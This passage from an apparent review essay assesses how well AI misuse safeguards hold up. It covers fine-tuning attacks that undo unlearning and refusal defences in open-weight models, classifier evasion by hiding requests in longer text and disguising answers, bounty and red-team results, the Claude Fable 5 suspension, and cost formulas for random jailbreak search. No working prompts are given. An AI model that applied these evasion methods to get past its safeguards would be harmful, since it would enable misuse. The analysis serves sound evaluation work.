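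Qi and colleagues kept their attacks within the limits that the designers had set, so they tested only what the designers had claimed. They accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases. They suggest modelling better claims on the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for an open-weight model would state the kinds of fine-tuning, the number of steps and the number of attempts that the safeguards can withstand, so that outsiders could check it.

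### Wider searches and cheaper attacks in 2026

Later tests covered many more models and defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result, as scored by StrongREJECT. It counted only attacks that reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search could choose a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to be useful. One model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers removed the limit.

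For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. TAR did best of these, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so TAR's lower score may partly reflect reduced capability rather than better protection.

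The researchers also tried to improve two of the defences by tuning them against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. This worked well in one case, where tuning a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, however, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter one scored 0.83. These scores are probably underestimates because *TamperBench* searches systematically, but its attacks aren't tailored to particular defences.

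An attacker may not need to fine-tune at all. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, re-tested TAR and SEAM, a defence that makes fine-tuning for harmful purposes damage the model's general abilities. They used two well-known, cheap attacks that involve no training. On a standard set of harmful requests, the success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were:

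| Model | No attack | Best attack without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 28% |

TAR was clearly better here, but how much better is uncertain. On another set of requests, the paper reports TAR's failure rate as 33% in one place and 77% in another, under what should be the same attack. The attack also allowed up to 96 tries at each request and needed only one to work. The number of tries matters less than it seems, because ten well-chosen tries achieved about 85% of the full effect on average.

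TAR's designers explicitly limited their claim to fine-tuning, so these results don't contradict it. But attackers can use other methods, and they would probably try the easier one first. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate it with much less effort by methods that leave its parameters unchanged.

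Across the field, designers claim much more resistance to fine-tuning than outside tests find. A review by Stephen Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Independent testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Machine unlearning is supposed to be a stronger safeguard than refusal training. If it has really removed dangerous knowledge from a model, an attacker can't get that knowledge by bypassing the model's refusals. Developers usually check this by testing whether the model's score on questions about the removed subject has fallen to chance.

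Tamirisa and colleagues tested two earlier unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the model's WMDP accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning, and after fine-tuning attacks, which typically ran for 500 steps. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that the attacks restored.

| Subject and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After attacks (average) | Share that returned |
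|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| Biology, LLMU | 70.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% | 77% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 91% |
| Chemistry, LLMU | 47.8% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 80% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 75% |
| Cybersecurity, LLMU | 46.4% | 27.6% | 41.3% | 73% |

These are averages over 24 to 26 attacks, so the strongest attacks recovered more. The measurements come from researchers promoting a rival method, but Qi and colleagues, who had none to promote, found much the same problem with TAR itself.

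An attacker who fine-tunes a model on biology texts might be teaching it the subject again, so the table alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. Qi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the defended models on material that shouldn't contain the knowledge the defenses were supposed to remove. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions. Those examples can't have supplied all the answers, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. The researchers fine-tuned the TAR model on the biology texts that TAR's designers had wanted it to retain, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. This result is slightly less clear, because general biology might help with some WMDP questions, but that is unlikely to account for most of the recovery.

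Jakub Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about other unlearning methods at about the same time, according to Qi and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues list a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger among those showing that even harmless fine-tuning can undo safeguards. They also quote a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves those abilities intact. On this account, most unlearning hides knowledge, and a little more training uncovers it.

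### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from their pretraining text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest.

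The filter has two stages. A program first looks for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and are kept without further review. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

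The strictest version removed every document the word list flagged, 8.42% of the main collection, without using the classifier. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase of training, so it kept more harmless science. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects with either version.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The filtered models resisted these attacks much better than models protected by Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke with jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over existing methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

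This result is much more convincing than one from equally long fine-tuning would have been for TAR, because better training settings can uncover hidden knowledge but can't recover facts the model never learned. The attacker has to supply those facts. Still, the designers ran the main test themselves, and it consisted of four long runs at a single learning rate. TAR failed because testers tried different settings, not because they trained for longer. *TamperBench* doesn't settle the question either, because it covers only defences based on refusal. The attack used 305 million tokens, which is large for this research but only about 1/1,800 of the model's training text. Someone with enough relevant text and computing power could presumably teach the model the subject.

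Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

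How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could read an easily found document without the model's help. That's true if the document states a simple fact, but a novice may be unable to follow a difficult paper that a capable model could explain and help apply. This weakness will probably get worse as models become better at reasoning about unfamiliar material.

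The test questions are another limitation because they measure knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. A model can also sometimes guess the answers. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46% on the biology part of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model couldn't compare the options.

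They tried to strengthen the defence by teaching models false information about biological threats. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Filtering makes most sense for harms that depend on rare knowledge. A model needs no special facts to write a convincing scam email, so removing documents would do little to prevent that. A developer also has to choose what to filter before training, and correcting a mistake requires expensive retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues published their results, several leading developers had said that they filtered their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked.

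## Human red-teaming of deployed models and what happened after release

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for attacks, close accounts and quickly change the safeguard. Experts who test such a model before release therefore measure one version of a safeguard that will soon change, while attackers keep studying it for as long as the model is on sale. Anthropic's classifiers are a good example of this process because the company has published test results for several successive versions.

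### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of rules for what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic uses language models to turn the rules into artificial conversations, then trains the classifiers on those conversations. The published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, combined an input classifier with an output classifier.

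Anthropic began with a bug bounty on a prototype. Participants had to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to a list of forbidden questions, and nobody did in over 3,000 hours. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less strict version. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the company reported that its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added about 23% to the cost of running the model, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* says limited its usefulness.

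In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the classifiers in an online demonstration with eight questions. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held over 300,000 chats. Four got through all eight questions, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is almost the same result as finding one in 3,700 hours. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, testers will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time (e^(−3,000/3,700)). The calculation is rough because the prototype was stricter and the participants were different, but it shows how easily a safeguard can pass one large bounty and fail the next without having become weaker.

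Anthropic's testers later found two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer text, where the input classifier didn't recognise it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, which worked because the output classifier never saw the question. Both methods make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack of this type and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability even less.

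An exchange classifier replaced the input classifier. It reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing. Running it took a lot of compute, so the next version screened all traffic with a small classifier and used a larger one to examine the roughly 10% that looked suspicious. The final version does the first screening with an activation probe and passes on about 5.5% of traffic for further examination.

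Anthropic tested each version by asking people for a jailbreak that would get the model to answer eight weapons questions. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if the model answered at least six of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Computing cost of the safeguard (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
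|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the previous generation added the 23% to inference compute that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final version adds a little under 1%. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final version flagged about 500 requests per million, compared with 3,800 per million for the system of early 2025. These figures come from very large volumes of traffic, so there is little reason to doubt them.

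The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. Testers made 198,000 attempts on it over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three redesigned systems together had 8 breaks, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, which is harder to explain by chance. But Anthropic changed the prizes and the questions along the way, and the classifiers protected different models.

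The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version also depends on how the term is defined. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, but it reports the test result for jailbreaks that get answers to all eight questions. The single high-risk jailbreak, which took its finder 30 hours, got answers to at least six, so it is arguably universal by the paper's own definition.

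In 569,000 attempts against the two-stage version, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an automated search had produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers of this type, though the search triggered many flags.

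### How long experts need

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested. These jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The increase from 10 minutes to over seven hours that Davies described in his talk comes from the institute's biological misuse tests of two models. The testers had to invent a new jailbreak for the second model, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

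The institute calls this a 40-fold difference in expert effort. This is real progress, but the figure compares only two models, and according to the report, progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the models and requests chosen. Some recent models can still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone can find online, while others released at about the same time take specialists many hours to break.

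How long a jailbreak takes depends as much on the subject of the request as on the model, so a time measured on biology doesn't apply to the whole model. A single model can take much longer to break for biological requests than for other harmful requests, since developers often build extra monitoring only for biology. Subjects that few people have innocent questions about are also easier to block. The testers also found gaps within a subject, where a model answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

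The type of access an attacker has also makes a large difference. Open-weight models took very little time to break, about the same as the worst-defended closed models. Customers who can fine-tune a model, or who use a version without some of the filters, may also find it easier to get past the safeguards than someone using the ordinary chat window.

In data from a public competition, the institute found almost no sign that more capable models are better at recognising an attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't. The institute thinks the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into it.

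The tester's standard for success also changes the result. The institute looks for jailbreaks that give accurate answers across a range of requests, but its comparison of the two models measures how often the model complied. It cautions that this may not reflect the real danger, because a compliant answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Anthropic's times have a different problem. Some rest on a single event, so one lucky participant could have reversed the order of the exchange classifier and the previous generation. The only attack that got answers to all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the four against the previous generation took 27 hours on average.

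The security company Gray Swan instead measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts at chemical misuse succeed 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed is 69% for Gemini 4 Neon and 25% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence does seem to help attackers. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

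A safeguard that only delays attackers can still be worth having. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall quickly, so eventually somebody will offer that ability without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute calls the time before this happens an adaptation buffer, during which governments and companies can prepare. On this view, a developer's safeguard only needs to last until other defences are ready, but one that takes seven hours of expert work to break is clearly not enough by itself.

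### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work only. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main thing preventing ordinary customers from using those abilities.

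According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, several private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said that narrow jailbreaks were possible against every safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

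On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

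The government cited its national security powers. According to Anthropic, the letter didn't explain the concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The officials had learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass, which had yielded a small number of vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration.

This would understandably alarm officials. The public model shared its abilities with one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* cites a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the US National Security Agency within hours. An official who knew this, and then heard that outsiders had got past the safeguards within days of the launch, could not be sure that the technique would work only for simple vulnerabilities. Anthropic assured the government that the problem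 was minor, but it also had a commercial reason to say so. If it was wrong, attackers would keep whatever they had obtained, whereas the government could lift a suspension at any time.

Anthropic replied that the model had revealed nothing dangerous, because the vulnerabilities were simple and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. The eight models that later reproduced the exploit included Anthropic's small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses and that recalling a model for any one of them would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

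Anthropic has the better argument on the Amazon finding. If eight weaker models can do the same thing, an attacker gains nothing by bypassing Fable 5. Techzine also judged the bypass minor, though it admitted that it knew little about the details. But the comparison covers only what the researchers had obtained so far, and the government needed to know what the same technique would have produced after another month of work on harder targets.

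Anthropic's own rules complicate the case slightly, because the one exploit demonstration seems to belong to a category that Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block, even though the exploit was easy. In July, the company published a list of what the classifiers should block. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find counts as low-risk, and the classifiers block much of it only as a precaution. Exploit development counts as high-risk, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

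Anthropic worked closely with the government on the new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the same Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

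Techzine reported that OpenAI, a competitor, was apparently unsettled by the order and released its GPT-5.6 models in stages instead of making them generally available at once.

### Whether the testing made a failed prediction

Anthropic's prediction that narrow jailbreaks would appear was correct, taken literally, since one did. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak, and still knew of none when the model became available again. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's search also found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5.

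Almost nothing could have proved the prediction wrong, because it included both a narrow jailbreak and, eventually, a universal one. A more useful forecast would have specified a minimum time, such as 500 hours for a team of five specialists with automated tools to find a universal jailbreak. If such a team had then found one after 50 hours, that would have counted against the forecast.

Thousands of hours of testing can support a number like that, but testing by itself can't rule out a universal jailbreak soon after release. If testers had spent 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, they could be 95% confident that people of similar skill would find fewer than about one per 1,000 hours. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in 100,000 of 100 million users spent an hour trying to break it, they would spend 1,000 hours in total. Most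 would be much less skilled than the testers, so they wouldn't necessarily succeed.

The testing did not predict the government's reaction. The testers had looked for broad access to dangerous abilities, but the government acted on a report of one narrow bypass. US officials had taken part in the testing before launch, so both sides knew about the safeguards and their limits. They had apparently not agreed on how serious a bypass would have to be to justify withdrawing the model.

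### Monitoring, bans and repairs

Anthropic says that its safeguards are meant to ensure that jailbreaks either are narrow or require a lot of resources to develop, and that monitoring should then catch the ones that work. Storing data for 30 days lets its staff investigate attacks on Fable 5 afterwards, although the company admits that this policy is a real drawback in its dealings with customers.

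Bans matter because most attackers fail many times before they succeed. The testers of the final Constitutional Classifiers system made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk break. If a developer closed every account after 100 such attempts, an attacker working at that rate would go through nearly 2,000 accounts per break. For the previous generation, with 13 breaks in 695,000 attempts, the attacker would go through about 535. The actual protection would be somewhat weaker, because the testers had no need to limit their attempts, while a careful attacker would make fewer and spread them out.

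Attackers can also develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model with a similar filter, or on a platform that nobody monitors closely, and may then need only a handful of attempts on the real target. How well this works depends on how well jailbreaks transfer between systems. Monitoring is most useful when attackers have to learn from the target's own responses, because each flagged attempt then gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

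Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 is a narrow repair that targets the behaviour in the Amazon report, and the 99% figure applies to that specific technique. The company hasn't given a figure for variations on it. FEAL's designers repeatedly failed to protect against variations on known attacks when they repaired their cipher. The exchange classifier was a broader repair. Anthropic had found that attackers could disguise answers from a classifier that didn't have access to the question, so it had the new classifier check both together. This made a whole family of attacks harder and reduced the share of harmless traffic that the system refused.

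Narrow repairs tend to be quicker, and a developer facing an active attack may have no alternative. But each one can add false alarms, as the Fable 5 repair did. A developer that makes enough of these repairs may irritate its customers and then come under pressure to loosen the safeguards again. Anthropic has already adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

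Changes in either direction make old test results less relevant. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release, but they were testing the classifiers of early June. Customers in July had a different cybersecurity classifier, and the biology classifier changed later. The new versions may well be better, but the earlier testing did not cover them. A developer that wants to keep claiming the same level of testing would have to repeat at least part of it after each significant change.

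Speed also depends on having staff ready to respond. Anthropic has promised that a team will watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It says it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. The company hasn't committed to a deadline for less serious cases.

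### What bounties and disclosure rules miss

Anthropic's classifier bounties asked for one jailbreak that answered a whole set of questions, so a participant who could answer only one or two had less reason to develop the method further. This is sensible if universal jailbreaks are the main danger, but such a bounty can run for thousands of hours and produce little evidence about narrow bypasses like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

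The people who join aren't a random sample of attackers either. Someone who wants to use or sell a jailbreak has no reason to report it for a prize. The most skilled testers may be working elsewhere, as the experts who broke the two-stage classifiers were. A larger prize would attract some of these testers, but it wouldn't attract an intelligence service.

Someone who finds a jailbreak outside a bounty program may have trouble reporting it. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of the most advanced models with any concrete route for such reports, and both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the article, leads FAR.AI and has contacts at many of the companies, but he and his co-author still describe an uneven experience. They say the companies listen but dispute how serious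 a finding is, decide for themselves when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI is paid to test safeguards and would benefit from stronger rules, but the complaint fits the Fable 5 case, in which Anthropic and the government disagreed sharply about severity.

Outside researchers have little leverage in such a dispute. A researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw can threaten to publish it if the company does nothing. But publishing a jailbreak for weapons questions could help the people the safeguard is meant to stop, so a responsible researcher may have to stay silent while the jailbreak keeps working. Even a short public notice can be risky if it helps attackers find the jailbreak.

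The rules on how researchers should report a finding to a developer also don't cover what happened with the Amazon report. Its finding reached the government before Anthropic knew exactly what the government was worried about. On 12 June, the company could only say which report it believed lay behind the order. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to hand over new safeguards for independent testing. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

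These promises should help officials more than the public. Anthropic's commitments to the government don't include publishing when it received each report, when it blocked the jailbreak, or whether a variation of the same method worked afterwards. Without those dates, outsiders can't calculate how long a typical jailbreak lasts, which would be one of the most informative numbers about any deployed safeguard. Developers could probably publish that number without revealing how the jailbreaks worked.

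### The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the first version of a scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) had described the field of safeguards for advanced models as nascent.

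Reviewers give a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. The first two measure its severity, and the last two measure how likely someone is to use it.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing tools and models | Comes close to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated types of cyberattack without a redesign |
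| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or specialised equipment to find | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that is easy to find, easy to use and works on everything still gets a low rating if attackers could already do the same things by other means. The developer should still deal with a problem that scores 0 through its ordinary security procedures.

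Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score 0 for capability gain on the company's draft scale from July. A finding with that score is classed as informational and isn't scored further. A shared scale might therefore have helped the company and the government discuss the problem in June. They would still have needed someone to run the comparison with other models, and to agree on whether the technique might do more than it had so far.

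The two scales measure capability gain against whatever tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it then would have been severe because, in the company's example, no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But a jailbreak's grade can also fall because a competitor has released an equally capable model with worse safeguards. In that case, the world has become more dangerous and the first developer's safeguard is no stronger, even though the grade is lower.

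Anthropic's draft leaves more room for judgement. Reviewers can set the final grade above the calculated score, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, but not below it. The draft's bands run from 0 to 4, and the company intends each to be several times more serious than the one before.

Neither scale is meant to grade the safeguard itself. A developer with one known critical jailbreak may have a better safeguard than a developer with none, if competent people have tested only the first developer's safeguard. Ease of discovery comes closest to measuring durability, but its score can change overnight. A jailbreak that took a team with a large computing budget months to find scores 0 while the team keeps it secret and 3 once somebody posts it online.

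## Estimating what a break costs

A severity scale grades jailbreaks that somebody has already found. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much work it would take to find the next one. Researchers have tried to estimate this in dollars, computing power and days of effort. All these estimates assume a particular search method, so they can be far too high for an attacker who uses a better one.

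### A sample from 100 million jailbreaks

FAR.AI's leaderboard study of July 2026 sampled a space of more than 100 million jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues tested their 1,000 random combinations, and the 500 that one experienced red-teamer had composed by hand, against 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and the other half were less technical but openly harmful.

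Running every combination on every request would have taken over two million prompts for four models, so the researchers used three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. This saved a lot of money and probably missed few effective combinations, since one that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

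| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 (estimate) |

Random search broke Grok and Gemini in every domain except biology, probably because their developers filter biology much more heavily than anything else. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini could answer, but under 3% in every other domain. The automated grader may also have contributed, because it missed a third of the biology successes in a check against human labels.

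Filtering one domain doesn't protect the others. Ten of the expert combinations were universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### What zero successes can show

The 0.3% bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a share p of the combinations are universal jailbreaks against some model. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss all of them is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

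(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/1000, or 0.3%

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the bound after n tries without a success is close to 3/n unless n is very small.

The bound is an average over the mix of attacks that the researchers drew from, and it applies only to that mix. They spread the draws about evenly over 23 core strategies (the part of a jailbreak that carries the harmful request), roughly 43 each, so the bound for any single strategy is about 7%. If one strategy worked in 5% of its combinations, the search had about an 11% chance of missing it.

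The bound also depends heavily on who is searching. The expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. A tester who tried only 100 random combinations against Gemini would find no universal jailbreak about 16% of the time, and could then correctly report that fewer than 3% of random combinations work. The expert would need about two tries to find one against the same model.

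For the same reason, the expert's 500 failed attempts against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are probably better evidence than the 1,000 random failures, although the rule of three gives them a looser bound of 0.6%. It is hard to say what population that 0.6% applies to, because one person chose the 500 attempts rather than sampling them at random. The expert also had to spread the attempts evenly over the core strategies instead of concentrating on the best ones, and did not tailor them to any model.

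Random search was better at showing where a model was weak than at measuring how weak it was. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert combinations had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. A developer could therefore use cheap random tests to decide which domain to fix first. The researchers couldn't check whether this also holds for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither search found a combination that worked on either model.

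### From success rates to dollars

The $58 and $278 in the table are simple averages. The researchers divided what they had spent on each model, about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. The researchers therefore also wrote a formula for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time:

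cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and, if it works on at least half, on 95 more. The share of candidates that pass the first test is s. It takes all 103 requests to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. N is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so N/W is the number of candidates tried for each success. R is a correction that raises the cost when the successful candidates closely resemble each other.

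With invented numbers, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 4% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, 20 pass both tests, and R is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.04 × 95 = 11.8 attempts per candidate and tries 1,000 / 20 = 50 candidates. The cost is 0.10 × 11.8 × 50 × 1.5, or about $89. If the attacker skipped the screen and made all 103 attempts on each candidate, the cost would be about $770.

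R is hard to justify for this attacker. Someone who tries a fixed list in random order will, on average, reach the first of ten successes equally quickly whether the ten are near-copies or unrelated. Variety matters more after the developer makes a fix, which will probably stop all the near-copies at once.

The two methods can give different answers about which domain is weakest. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber was the cheapest domain in which to break Grok, at an average of $24. The formula gives $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains that random search broke. The ranking of the models is much more stable. When the researchers varied the screen's settings, the typical cost of breaking Gemini ranged from $285 to $3,300, but Grok was always cheaper to break than Gemini, and the other two models were always more expensive.

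If a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the researchers set W to 3, following the rule of three, and report the result as a lower limit. The limit is the same, $14,200, for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, including biology on Grok, so we can't tell from it whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

If a universal jailbreak exists, $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost of finding one, with 95% confidence. The researchers describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend, but if 0.3% of the combinations worked, an attacker who spent only $1,420 would have about a 10% chance of finding one. The estimate also covers only the price of the queries, not the cost of building the toolkit or replacing any accounts the developer bans. Timm and colleagues accept that their figures are more useful for comparing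 models than as absolute prices.

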